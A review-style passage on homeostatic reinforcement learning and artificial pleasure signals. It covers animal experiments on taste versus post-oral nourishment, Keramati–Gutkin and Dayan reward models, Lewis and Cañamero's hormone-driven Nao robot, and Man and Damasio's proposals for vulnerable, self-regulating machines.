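In 1969 David McFarland trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. He then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount into the stomach through a tube for the other. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The first group pecked the yellow key more and more, then slowed as their thirst eased. The second group never took up pecking it, although it would have relieved their thirst just as well.

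McFarland also varied how much of the water went by each route. The animals stopped after the same total amount whatever the proportions, so water in the stomach satisfied their thirst without rewarding them.

Keramati and Gutkin explain this by separating the real effect of an outcome on the body, *K*, from the effect that its taste predicts, *K̂*. The agent computes its reward from the prediction,

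*r* = *d*(*H*) − *d*(*H* + *K̂*),

while its internal state changes by *K*. Take the agent with a set point of 10 and an energy level of 4, for which a meal of 2 units is worth 20. If the meal goes in by tube, *K̂* is 0 and so is the reward, although the agent's energy still rises to 6. If half the meal goes by each route, *K̂* is 1 and the reward is 11. Saccharin has the opposite effect. If it tastes like 2 units of food, the agent gets a reward of 20 but stays at level 4, so the next sip is worth 20 again.

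In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, agents with a stomach tube learned to expect nothing from the yellow key and stopped pecking it. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that an animal that gets a larger share of its water by mouth will respond faster and be full sooner.

The taste estimate also improves the model's account of Cabanac's sugar experiment. People who spat out the sugar found it pleasant throughout, although it should have given them no reward if reward depended on the real change in the body. With the taste estimate, every sample the agent spits out at level 4 gives a reward of 20, while each one it swallows reduces the reward from the next. This version of the reward is closer to alliesthesia than the original because it responds to the taste itself, and the same taste gives a reward of 20 at level 4 and −4 at level 10. Later work does not always keep the taste estimate, and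 in their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues define the reward from the real change alone.

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, taste affects reward but not satiation, which now looks too simple. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) studied sham drinking, in which an animal drinks without absorbing the water. Sham drinking still suppressed thirst, and for tens of minutes it reduced the activity of the neurons that promote thirst, in proportion to how much the animal had drunk. The effect faded when the animals sham drank repeatedly, so they must have learned it.

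A homeostatic agent with a realistic delay between drinking and absorption would need something similar. If its water level didn't change until ten minutes after it started drinking, every sip in that time would be as rewarding as the first, and it would drink far too much. Its taste estimate would have to reduce the deficit the agent acts on as well as produce a reward.

### What the stomach can teach

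Nourishment in the stomach is somewhat rewarding. Rats can learn from milk injected there, although milk taken by mouth is a stronger reward. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) describes how Holman investigated the difference in 1968. Earlier researchers had found that rats would press a bar for food delivered through a tube in the nose, apparently without tasting it. But the food was cold and chilled the throat. When Holman warmed the food or put the tube directly into the stomach, the rats were much less likely to press. The few that did seemed to be licking and gnawing the bar, and rats did not press for food at all when the bar was retractable and they had little chance to lick it. They did press for food when Holman added a weak saccharin solution, but they would not press for the saccharin alone.

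Holman then gave hungry rats two flavours of saccharin on different days, and infused eggnog into their stomachs after one flavour and water after the other. When the rats later chose between the flavours without infusions, about 65% of what they drank was the flavour paired with eggnog, though the preference lasted only 20 minutes. Sclafani's laboratory later produced a 96% preference with a starch-based sugar in rats that had unlimited food.

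Grove and colleagues found the same kind of learning with water. A pump put water into mice's stomachs when they licked one flavoured drink and salt solution when they licked another. After three one-hour sessions with each drink, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that had come with water. In another version, the mice had only ten minutes to drink, and the experimenters silenced their dopamine neurons after taking the bottle away. These mice did not learn the preference, so the late signal from the body was necessary for learning the flavour's value.

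Animals readily learn to prefer a flavour paired with food delivered to the stomach, but they are poor at learning to press a bar for it. This is still somewhat disputed because hungry mice will lick a dry spout for fat or glucose delivered to the stomach, though Sclafani points out that licking also stimulates the mouth.

Another of Sclafani's findings is hard to reconcile with drive reduction itself. Hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a form of glucose they could not use for energy, but not one paired with fructose, which does supply energy. The gut seems to respond to glucose through a particular sensor. If so, the sensor's signal is also an estimate of the benefit, one that arrives later than taste and is usually more accurate.

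### A bonus for tasty food

Keramati and Gutkin also let taste affect reward through a constant bonus, *T*, for very palatable food. This bonus makes the agent settle above its set point. In their simulations, agents offered both ordinary and palatable food strongly preferred the palatable food.

An exaggerated taste estimate could not produce this overeating by itself, because it makes food more attractive to a hungry agent but less attractive to a full one. Suppose a food adds 1 unit of energy but tastes as if it added 2. At level 5 the agent gets a reward of 16, where an accurate estimate would give it 9. But at level 9 the reward is 0, and at level 10 it is −4, because by that estimate the agent would overshoot. Keramati and Gutkin make a full agent keep eating by adding a bonus that does not depend on need.

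Keramati and Gutkin link the taste component of reward to the brain's opioids. Drugs that block opioids lower people's ratings of how pleasant palatable food is and weaken rats' affective reactions to it. These drugs also make animals give up sooner when working for food, and drugs that stimulate opioid receptors have the opposite effect. Keramati and Gutkin attribute this influence mainly to opioids raising dopamine levels in the nucleus accumbens.

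This evidence does not make *T* a good model of liking. Opioid drugs can increase how much a rat eats even at brain sites where they reduce its liking reactions, so more eating may only mean more wanting. Sung and Small cite similar evidence that ultra-processed foods led people to eat more, although they did not rate these foods as more pleasant, and that GLP-1 agonists, which reduce appetite, do not appear to work by making food less pleasant. *T* is also the same whether the agent is starving or full, so if it stood for the pleasure of a tasty food, that pleasure would show no alliesthesia.

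### Liking as a loan

Dayan keeps liking separate from the reward it predicts. In his account, the nourishment that the gut detects is the true reward, and the taste is an early estimate of it that the animal can later correct. The estimate enters learning as potential-based shaping, the kind of extra reward that speeds learning without changing the best policy. Without discounting, the prediction error becomes

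δ = *r*(*s*) + [φ(*s′*) − φ(*s*)] + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*).

Here φ is the potential, a number that is high in states where the animal has tasted something good. The change in φ, in square brackets, is the hedonic signal.

In Dayan's example, the animal finds the morsel with a probability of 0.3. When it does, the gut signals a reward of 1, ten steps after the start. An ordinary learner of this kind corrects its estimates one step further back with each morsel, so its estimate for the starting state doesn't change until the eleventh morsel, which takes about 37 attempts on average.

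Now let φ be 1 from the first taste until digestion and 0 otherwise. The first morsel produces an error of +1 as soon as the animal tastes it, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value of the starting state immediately rises to 0.1. When the gut delivers its reward of 1, φ drops from 1 to 0, which cancels the reward. Dayan compares liking to a loan that the body's later signal has to repay.

Dayan also simulated a taste signal that faded steadily before digestion was complete. Each small drop in φ produced a negative error, so the value of the starting state rose quickly, dipped for a while and then recovered as the animal learned about the nourishment still to come.

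This account can explain why rats without dopamine lose interest in food but still like sugar, which a single reward could not. If the brain computes φ from the taste and dopamine carries the resulting prediction error, then losing dopamine would disrupt the error but leave the reaction to the taste intact. The account also fits an experiment that Dayan cites, in which sugar and the calorie-free sweetener sucralose caused the same amount of dopamine release in the lower part of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens.

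### Three flavours

Dayan simulated three foods in which sweetness and nourishment did not always go together.

| Flavour | Taste signal φ | Nourishment *r* | Learned value at first | Learned value in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sweet, very nourishing | 0 | 2 | Stays near 0, then rises slowly | 2 |
| Very sweet, no nourishment | 2 | 0 | Rises fast | 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nourishing | 1 | 1 | Rises fast | 1 |

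The learning rate was 0.4, so by Dayan's equation the first taste raises the value of the very sweet flavour to 0.8 and that of the moderately sweet one to 0.4. The flavour without sweetness stays at 0 until digestion because the animal has no earlier sign of nourishment. The very sweet food turns out to provide no nourishment to support the early estimate, so the value of its flavour later falls back to 0. An inexperienced animal should therefore choose the very sweet food without nourishment, and an experienced one should choose the nourishing food that isn't sweet. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

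At the end of the simulation, φ for the very sweet flavour is still 2. The simulated animal likes the flavour as much as it did at the start but does not want it. Keramati and Gutkin's model does not separate liking from wanting.

But Dayan keeps the taste signal φ at 2 whether the animal is hungry or full, so liking in this simulation shows no alliesthesia. He notes that a food's sweetness can match its nourishment only for a given motivational state, but he does not simulate a change of state.

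He does discuss one way φ could change. Animals that become ill after eating a food often come to dislike its taste, even if the food did not cause the illness. This differs from alliesthesia because the animal has learned the dislike from a bad experience and keeps it after its bodily state returns to normal. The women who found caramels unpleasant after half an hour had not learned anything bad about them.

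Good experiences seem to change liking less. According to Dayan, when an animal discovers that a flavour is nourishing, its liking for the taste changes only slightly compared with its wanting. Researchers had expected increased liking to explain the animal's new preference. Sung and Small report that signals from the gut can also make people eat more of a flavoured food without making them consciously like it more.

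### Making the taste signal depend on need

Dayan's learner would show something like alliesthesia if φ depended on the internal state. The simplest choice is to set φ, after a taste, to the drive reduction predicted from that taste. The shaping theorem allows this if the agent's state includes both its internal variables and what it has tasted but not yet digested.

The resulting agent first reacts to a taste just as Keramati and Gutkin's agent does, but the reward it receives for the taste is later subtracted. The table shows the reward each agent receives at level 4 for 2 units of food, real or only tasted, ignoring discounting.

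| What the agent gets | Keramati and Gutkin: at the taste | Keramati and Gutkin: at digestion | Need-dependent shaping: at the taste | Need-dependent shaping: at digestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food by mouth | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Saccharin | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Food by stomach tube | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With shaping, saccharin has no overall value, and the agent can learn this while still responding to its taste. Food delivered by tube has a value of 20, but the reward comes late. This fits the experiments with rats and mice fairly well. A reward that arrives minutes after a bar press is hard to connect with the press, but the animal may still connect it with a distinctive flavour. Keramati and Gutkin's agent can learn from food in the stomach only if it also revises what it expects from a taste.

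### One estimate for the senses and one for the body

Dayan takes the idea further and suggests that there may be no external reward at all. Evolution could have equipped animals with a function of their internal state that estimates something like how long they will live. A change in this estimate would take the place of reward. The brain would then add together two shaping functions, one based on the senses and associated with liking, the other based on the body and associated with wanting:

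δ = [change in φ<sub>senses</sub>] + [change in φ<sub>body</sub>] + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*).

If φ<sub>body</sub> is minus the drive, its change is Keramati and Gutkin's drive reduction. Homeostatic reward would then be the wanting half of the system, and an agent with only this reward would lack the half associated with liking.

The body's function and the senses' function cannot both be shaping in the strict sense. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so without another reward the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. The body's function therefore has to act as a true reward, as drive reduction does in an agent that discounts the future. Only the senses' function can be shaping, which gives reward early and subtracts it later.

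The division also places need in the body, but in alliesthesia need changes the response to a taste. Sodium-depleted rats liked strong salt the first time they tasted it in that state, before it could have had much effect on their bodies. So φ<sub>senses</sub> would have to depend on the body's state as well as the taste.

### Salt, lithium and dopamine

Alexia Duriez and colleagues modelled this combination of taste and need in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023). Their agent computes reward from a taste estimate, as Keramati and Gutkin's does, but it also corrects the estimate after each drink:

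*K̂* ← *K̂* + ε(*K* − *K̂*),

where ε is the learning rate. The estimate for a salty taste starts above zero, as if the agent were born expecting salt to contain sodium.

Duriez and colleagues compared simulated agents with rats that could choose between ordinary salt (sodium chloride) and either potassium chloride or lithium chloride. Lithium chloride tastes like ordinary salt to a rat but contains no sodium. Sodium-depleted rats drank the lithium about as readily as the sodium and largely ignored the potassium, and the agents did the same. This is a weak test because the researchers had tuned the agents to match the rats' low potassium intake and had given sodium and lithium the same taste estimate.

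The comparison with dopamine is more informative. Two of Duriez's co-authors, Jackson Cone and Mitchell Roitman, had earlier helped measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while salt solutions flowed into rats' mouths. In depleted rats, sodium and lithium triggered dopamine release, but potassium did not. The response was larger for the first five of ten sodium infusions than for the last five. Both taste and need therefore affected the signal. The agent's prediction errors followed both patterns, although Duriez and colleagues had fitted the model only to drinking. However, each comparison included only five or six rats, and the researchers scaled the data, so the comparisons could test only the relative sizes of the responses.

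Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, tracked the decline more closely. In the depleted rats that became satiated, dopamine responses dropped sharply, and appetitive behaviour dropped just afterwards. Both drops came only after the infusions had supplied as much sodium as depletion typically removes. This timing fits a homeostatic model, but the sharpness of the dopamine drop is harder to explain. With the squared drive used in the earlier examples, each infusion should lower the reward for the next by the same amount, so the decline should be gradual.

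The two ways of correcting a misleading taste also lead to different predictions. If a depleted agent has only lithium, Duriez and colleagues predict that it will drink at first and then stop as its taste estimate falls towards zero. The taste of real salt would then produce no reward either, since the agent can't tell the two apart. In Dayan's model, the value would fall but the response to the taste would remain. Researchers could test which is right by filming the faces of depleted rats that have learned that a salty taste brings no sodium. Lithium would be a poor choice for this experiment because it makes rats ill, and the illness itself could turn them against the taste.

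### Adding a signal for liking to a homeostatic agent

A homeostatic agent would need three features to have a separate signal that acts as liking. Tasting food and benefiting from it would have to be different events in its body. The agent would have to compute a signal from the taste and its current deficit as soon as it received the food. It would also have to store the food's learned value separately, so that sweet food with no bodily benefit could lose value while the taste signal stayed strong. Duriez's agent has the first two features but not the third, because correcting its taste estimate also weakens its response to the taste.

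Engineers would have little reason to build a separate taste signal just to make an agent learn faster, since better starting estimates of value would have the same effect. Dayan accepts this equivalence but rejects better starting estimates as a model of animals, because they do not keep the processing of taste separate from learning. A rat's tongue and lip movements are evidence that the two are separate. In Dayan's kind of agent, the taste signal only corrects the values, so a designer could delete it after training and the agent would eat exactly as before.

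## Robots with a simulated pleasure signal

A pleasure signal can also immediately affect an agent's behavior without teaching it anything. Matthew Lewis and Lola Cañamero built a robot with such a signal, a simulated hormone that makes food and drink more attractive for a few seconds after each bite. A few years earlier, Cañamero had worked on a simulated agent that learned from pleasure as its reward.

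### Hedonic value as a reward formula

In *Hedonic Value* (2013), Cos, Cañamero and colleagues start with the example of a meal that gives less pleasure as the eater fills up. They wanted an artificial agent to similarly value outcomes according to its internal state.

The simulated agent had three deficits: hunger, fatigue and curiosity. It wandered at random until it found an object, then chose whether to eat it, shelter in it or interact with it. Not every object allowed all three. A set of neural networks learned which behaviour to prefer, and a separate network learned the value of each state. One time in five, the agent ignored its preference and chose at random to keep exploring.

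Write **d** for the list of deficits before a behaviour and **d′** for the list afterwards. The reward is

*r* = (**d** − **d′**) · **d′** / [(1 + λ) |**d′**|<sup>2</sup>],

where |**d′**| is the overall size of the remaining deficits. The dot product multiplies the fall in each deficit by what is left of that deficit, and adds up the results. The number λ is higher where the agent meets objects more often, so rewards are larger in poor environments.

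The table leaves out λ and shows the reward for a meal that reduces hunger by 0.2 on a scale where 1 is close to death.

| Hunger before the meal | Hunger the only deficit | Fatigue also at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 0.04 |

When hunger is the only deficit, the meal gives a nearly full agent seven times the reward it gives a starving one. This is the reverse of alliesthesia, and of the example that Cos and colleagues started from. They designed the formula to give larger rewards near the set point. The reward turns negative only if the meal takes the agent past its set point. For example, it is −2 if hunger goes from 0.1 to −0.1. When the agent is also very tired, the reward for food rises with hunger, so whether its "hedonic value" resembles alliesthesia depends on its level of fatigue.

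Cos and colleagues ran the agent 20 times in each of three environments. In the ideal one, every object allowed every behaviour. In the abundant one, half the objects were food, half were shelter, and the agent could interact with all of them. In the scarce one, each object served a single purpose. Once trained, the agent needed an average of 11 behaviours to satisfy all its deficits in the ideal environment, 18 in the abundant one and 26 in the scarce one. About 88% of its behaviours relieved a deficit in the abundant environment, compared with 54% in the scarce one. Its average deficits were still small in both, at about 0.05 and 0.035 respectively.

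The agent's strategy also changed with the environment. Its choices matched its most urgent deficit 72% of the time in the ideal environment and 65% in the abundant one. In the scarce environment, it mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed, which makes sense if the next chance may be a long way off.

Cos and colleagues conclude that the way an agent processes reward strongly influences how it adapts. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they compared environments and used the same formula in all of them, changing only the factor λ. Since λ was constant within each environment, it left the best policy there unchanged, so the change of strategy must have come from the environments. The larger rewards may have helped the agent learn faster where objects were scarce, as Cos and colleagues suggest, but they didn't test the agent in that environment without the larger rewards.

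They describe an agent with a fixed reward but didn't test one either. The agent they describe is a "compulsive glutton" that keeps eating when it is full and neglects its other needs. They accept that an agent can learn adaptive behaviour from a fixed reward.

### A hormone that makes food more attractive

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, used a robot that did not learn. The robot, a small humanoid called Nao, walked around a walled arena two metres square looking for red balls (food) and green balls (drink). It had two internal variables, energy and hydration, each with a set point of 100. The deficit in each grew by 0.4 a second, and the robot "died" if either deficit reached 100. If both deficits started at 20 and it found nothing, it would last 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Each bite reduced the matching deficit by 10, and the balls never ran out.

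The robot's hunger and thirst each produce a motivation:

motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue size.

The cue size is how large the nearest matching ball appears in the robot's camera image, or zero if none is in view. The factor α determines how much the sight of a ball matters. The robot generally acts on the stronger motivation.

Suppose the food deficit is 50, the drink deficit is 60, and the robot is next to a food ball with a cue size of 1 but can't see any drink. With α at 0.1, its hunger is 55 and its thirst is 60, so it looks for drink. With α at 0.26, its hunger is 63, so it eats.

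The pleasure hormone controls α, which is a hundredth of the hormone level. Every half-second, the robot calculates each deficit's second derivative (the rate of change of its rate of change). If a deficit has begun to fall faster, its second derivative is negative, and the robot releases hormone in proportion. A bite produces a second derivative of about −40. Lewis and Cañamero multiply its size by 0.4, so a bite releases 16 units. The hormone then decays towards a background level of 10, with half of the excess disappearing every 3.3 seconds. One bite therefore raises α from 0.10 to 0.26, and 3.3 seconds later α has fallen to 0.18.

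Under this rule, a robot releases hormone when the trend in its deficit improves. A robot that drank in a steady stream would release hormone only when it started, even though its deficit kept falling. The Nao releases it at every bite because each bite suddenly lowers the deficit. Lewis and Cañamero interpret a positive second derivative of the deficit as displeasure, but they left displeasure out of these experiments. Had they included it, every bite would have brought an equal amount of displeasure half a second after the pleasure, when the deficit stopped falling.

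### The same pleasure for a starving robot and a full one

The rule for releasing the hormone does not include the size of the deficit, so a bite releases 16 units whether the robot is close to death or has almost satisfied its hunger. The only exception is a deficit below 10. If the deficit can't go below zero, a bite at a deficit of 5 reduces it by only 5 and releases about 8 units.

The table compares the hormone with two quantities that do depend on need. The third column shows how much the hormone from one bite adds to the robot's motivation for the next bite when the cue size is 1. The last column shows the reward for the same bite in Keramati and Gutkin's model, if the drive is the square of the deficit.

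| Deficit before the bite | Hormone released | Added motivation for the next bite | Reward for drive reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 16 | 12.8 | 1,700 |
| 50 | 16 | 6.4 | 900 |
| 20 | 16 | 1.6 | 300 |

If the hormone stands for pleasure, this robot shows almost no alliesthesia, because its eighth bite releases as much hormone as its first. The robot stops eating because its motivation falls as its deficit shrinks.

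The motivation is closer to wanting, because it depends on the sight of a ball as well as on need, and it determines what the robot pursues. The factor α resembles the need factor κ of Zhang and colleagues, but κ depends on the state of the body, while α depends mainly on whether the robot has just eaten or drunk. A single α applies to both food and drink, so a bite of food also makes any drink in view more attractive, whereas the rats' need for sodium made only the salt lever more attractive.

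### Persistence without distraction

Lewis and Cañamero compared an α that varied with the hormone against three fixed values: 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6. The lowest equals α at the hormone's background level. They ran each version ten times, for up to six minutes a run. In the first experiment, four food balls and four drink balls were in plain view around the walls. In the second, a box blocked the view across the arena, with all the food on one side and all the drink on the other.

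The robot's discomfort was 100 minus the geometric mean of its energy and hydration. If these are 80 and 20, their geometric mean is 40 and discomfort is 60, higher than the average deficit of 50. Discomfort reached 100 only when the robot died, and was scored as 100 for the rest of that run.

| α | Mean discomfort, easy arena | Mean discomfort, hard arena | Deaths in ten runs, hard arena |
|---|---|---|---|
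| Fixed at 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Set by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

In the easy arena, no robot died and the highest α was best. In the hard arena, the highest α gave the lowest average discomfort but caused more deaths than the middle α. A robot with a high α stays with the food in front of it while its thirst grows, and a single large deficit is enough to kill it.

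The robot was no more comfortable or safe with the hormone than with the middle or high fixed values. Lewis and Cañamero reply that they hadn't tuned the hormone's settings, which is reasonable. With ten runs per condition, the difference between two deaths and five could also easily be chance. But the case for the hormone then has to rest on how the robot behaved.

They looked at persistence, which is continuing with one resource after the other has become the more urgent need, and opportunism, which is setting off towards a resource that isn't the most urgent. With a fixed α, more persistence generally came with more opportunism, because a high α makes every visible ball more attractive all the time. The robot with the hormone was about as persistent as one with α at 0.35 but only about as opportunistic as one with α at 0.1.

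The timing of the hormone explains this. The hormone is high just after a bite, when the robot is next to the ball it is eating, and has usually returned to its background level by the time the robot is searching again. The robot therefore finishes its meal but is not easily distracted on its way to the next one. This is an advantage of a signal that rises when the robot gets food. No single fixed α could reproduce it, although a simple timer that raised α for a few seconds after every bite probably could.

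### Pleasure that serves no need

In the third experiment, Lewis and Cañamero added what they call purely hedonic pleasure, which they compare to food "tasting good". Whenever the robot consumed either resource, it released 40 extra units of hormone, regardless of how its deficits changed. Each bite now reduced the deficit by only 7 and released about 22 units in the usual way. The arena had either four food balls and four drink balls or six food balls and two drink balls, with ten runs in each condition.

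| Balls in the arena | Extra hormone from | Mean discomfort | Deaths in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 food, 4 drink | Neither | 47.4 | 0 |
| 4 food, 4 drink | Drink | 43.4 | 0 |
| 6 food, 2 drink | Neither | 57.6 | 4 |
| 6 food, 2 drink | Drink | 50.1 | 1 |
| 6 food, 2 drink | Food | 52.2 | 3 |

Extra pleasure from the scarce drink helped because the robot drank more whenever it found some, which left it a larger reserve for the next search. Extra pleasure from the plentiful food also lowered discomfort, which Lewis and Cañamero had not expected. They explain that the robot ate for longer, which let its thirst grow. When it then reached a drink ball, thirst remained its most urgent need for longer, so it drank more too. Its average deficits fell, but the gap between them widened.

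Lewis and Cañamero conclude that even pleasure unrelated to need can help a robot survive. However, the extra 40 units nearly tripled the hormone released by a bite, and a higher α had already lowered discomfort in the first experiment, so the benefit may have come from having more hormone, whatever released it. They point out that they could have produced a similar amount by increasing the ordinary release for one resource, since all the balls were equally nutritious.

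The two kinds of pleasure would differ if some balls were less nutritious. A ball with half the nourishment would release about 11 units instead of 22 in the usual way, so the robot would leave it sooner. With the extra pleasure, the ball would release 51 units instead of 62, and the robot would stay. This could keep the robot alive where only poor food is available. An extra signal would also be useful to a robot that digested slowly, as taste is to an animal. The drawback is that the robot might become attached to something pleasant but not nourishing.

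Biological evidence supports separating the two. *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, a 2021 review, reports that different brain circuits encode the sensory, hedonic and metabolic values of sugar in parallel. *Sugar addiction* describes mice that preferred sugar to sucralose, while mice lacking a certain type of glucose-sensing neuron did not. When researchers activated these neurons while mice drank sucralose, the mice came to prefer sucralose to sugar. These experiments show that nourishment can affect wanting separately from taste, but because they measured preference, they don't show that the mice liked the sucralose more.

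A pleasant taste made the robot eat more, but the reviews disagree about whether it does the same in animals. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* holds that palatability affects what people eat but not how much, whereas *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* (2026) treats palatability as a partly independent cause of overeating.

Neither of the robot's two kinds of pleasure depends on how hungry it is, so "unrelated to need" is also a misleading way to distinguish them. The usual hormone release depends on how much nourishment a bite contains, and the extra release does not. Lewis and Cañamero suggest, but did not build, a later version that could give more pleasure from a resource the robot has not consumed for some time. This would look more like alliesthesia because deficits grow between meals, but the pleasure would depend on the time since the last meal rather than on the need itself.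 An experimenter could tell the two apart by reducing the robot's food deficit without letting it eat and checking whether the next bite released less hormone.

### Is the hormone more than a gain control?

Roboticists differ in how freely they apply words for feelings to robots. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) describes a Roomba vacuum cleaner returning to its charger as already handling a "distressed" state. The robot arm in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) turns pressure on its skin into a number called "pain gain", but the paper describes this as artificial nociception, the detection of possible damage, and not as subjective pain.

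In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed a test for such names, described in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021). He complained that a programmer who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what has to be shown. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone can be convinced that G0034 does some part of understanding.

Described without the word "pleasure", the hormone is a number that rises by 16 with each bite and fades within seconds. While it is raised, the robot is more attracted to the balls it sees. Engineers would call this a gain control, because eating temporarily strengthens the robot's response to the balls.

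Some of this resembles liking. The number rises when the robot receives food, not when it sees food, and it is separate from the robot's motivation. Unlike Dayan's taste signal, it directly affects what the robot does next. Without the hormone, α would stay at 0.1, the setting at which nine out of ten robots died in the hard arena. Berridge describes liking by itself as a triggered state that has no target until incentive salience supplies one. The hormone fits this description because it favours neither food nor drink until one of them is in view. Lewis and Cañamero accordingly present their mechanism as a link between liking and wanting.

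But the simulated pleasure hormone affects only wanting, through α. Rats without dopamine still show liking in their facial reactions. If we disconnected the robot's hormone from α, however, it would still rise at every bite but change nothing else in the robot, so an observer would have no evidence of it except its value in the program.

Lewis and Cañamero also use "pleasure" for the fixed values of α, which they compare to a constant background level of hormone, a drug or a pathological condition. In this sense, a robot with α fixed at 0.6 is in a state of high pleasure even when it is dying of thirst with no ball in sight. The word here refers only to the gain setting, since no food has triggered a response.

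In *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research* (2019), Cañamero defends calling the signal "pleasure" on the grounds that pleasures share a liking that makes the creature tend to continue what it is doing. The robot has this tendency, but so did Nguyen and Berridge's rats, which kept going back to the electrified rod. A tendency to continue is therefore evidence of wanting, and showing that the robot also has liking would take other evidence.

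The choice of name looks even more like a matter of interpretation in light of earlier robots from the same group. When two robots competed for the same resources, a hormone released in high need made them overlook the resource they needed less, or ignore their bump sensors and push the other robot out of the way. Cañamero calls this "flee-fight" behaviour. Another hormone made a robot register damage before a predator robot had reached it, which Cañamero compares to anxiety. All these hormones adjust how strongly the robot responds to what it senses. One of them counts as "pleasure" because food releases it, but food could trigger a timer just as well.

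Cañamero recognises the problem in the same 2019 paper, asking what would justify calling part of a program an "amygdala" and how misleading this might be, and referring to a robot's pleasure "or its functional robot equivalent". Cañamero also argues that robots can be more than simulations, using an example from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. An artificial satellite is a moon, not a simulation of one, because it obeys the same laws in the same surroundings. By the same reasoning, a robot that has to find its own food would have some of the key features of emotion, not merely imitate them.

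The Nao robot walked and searched in a real room with real obstacles, but its hunger was simulated. Its "energy" was a number that rose when its hand reached a red plastic ball, and the experimenters recharged its actual battery during breaks between runs.

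## Soft robots and machines that can be damaged

The Nao robot's "energy" was separate from its battery charge. If the battery had run flat during a meal, the robot would have stopped while its "energy" was still rising. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio want robots whose needs come from the machine's own condition.

### Man and Damasio's proposal

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that researchers tend to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Today's robots pursue goals that their designers chose, and nothing happens to the robots if they fail. A living thing's first goal is to keep its body in a state compatible with life. On this view, feelings are the mental expression of how well that is going. A machine with something like homeostasis might therefore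 acquire a motivation of its own and a way to evaluate its behaviour that resembles feeling.

In a passage quoted by the website Nerdist, Man and Damasio propose to begin "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability" into robots, which engineers usually armour to make them last longer. A soft body tears or punctures easily, and if it is full of sensors, the robot can register the damage as it happens. Deep learning would connect this information about the body with information about the outside world. Man and Damasio draw on research into how networks and brains relate one sense to another, such as sight and sound. A similar network might learn to relate the sight of a thorn bush to the punctures the robot got from walking into one.

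They claim that such a robot might behave better by "acting as if" it had feelings, even if it never had an inner life like a person's. They do not promise that it would have experiences.

### What engineers have built

Some of the materials for robots that can sense damage exist. Markvicka (2019) describes a rubbery skin containing droplets of liquid metal. When something cuts or punctures the skin, the droplets burst and form a new electrical path, which a circuit can detect. On a soft inflatable figure, the skin detected a puncture and controlled a fan that kept the figure from deflating.

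This figure's air pressure is more literally an internal variable than the Nao's energy, because the figure goes limp without air whatever its program does. But the response is a reflex that links a sensor to a fan, much as a smoke alarm links a sensor to a siren.

Markvicka (2018) reports self-repairing circuits made with similar droplets. The burst droplets reroute electrical signals without interruption, and a soft four-legged robot kept working after significant damage. This is useful, but it is in tension with Man and Damasio's idea, because a robot whose circuits heal before anything goes wrong doesn't need to detect the damage.

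Ordinary walking robots have bodily limits too, and often stop because their motors overheat long before the battery is empty. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot to walk in a way that spares its motors. Carrying a 5 kg load, the robot overheated and shut down after 19 minutes with an ordinary learned gait, but walked for 174 minutes with the new one, until the battery ran out. The trained policy doesn't receive the motor temperatures as an input, so it has no interoception of their heat and can't respond differently to the same event when the motors are hot than when they are cool.

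*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) describes a reward that does depend on temperature. For each motor, the designers subtract

2 × max(0, rate of warming − γ<sub>*T*</sub>(*T*<sub>max</sub> − *T*)),

where *T* is the motor's temperature, *T*<sub>max</sub> is its limit and γ<sub>*T*</sub> is a constant. Suppose the limit is 80 °C and γ<sub>*T*</sub> is 0.01 per second. Warming by 0.2 °C a second then costs nothing at 40 °C, but at 75 °C it costs 0.3. The same warming is harmless to a cool motor and bad for a hot one, and here the need belongs to a real machine. However, the formula never makes warming good, however cold the motor is, so it can produce only one side of thermal alliesthesia.

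### A network that changes its own ability to learn

Man and Damasio also tested their idea without a body, in *Need is All You Need* (2022), written with Hartmut Neven of Google. They objected that earlier "homeostatic" programs only kept an arbitrary number within a range, and that this number did not have to affect how the program worked. They chose an internal variable that does affect it, the learning rate, which determines how much a neural network changes after each example.

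Their network learned to recognise handwritten digits, which also affected its learning rate. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, the network could accept or reject the current digit's effect. To decide, it simulated training on recent images twice, once at its current learning rate and once at the altered one. It accepted the effect if the altered rate gave more correct answers. The rate started at 0.005 and could change by 0.0005 at a time.

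The value of a digit to the network therefore depended on the network's internal state. A nine was worth accepting when the network was learning too slowly and worth rejecting when it was learning too fast. The designers did not program a set point, because the best learning rate depended on the task.

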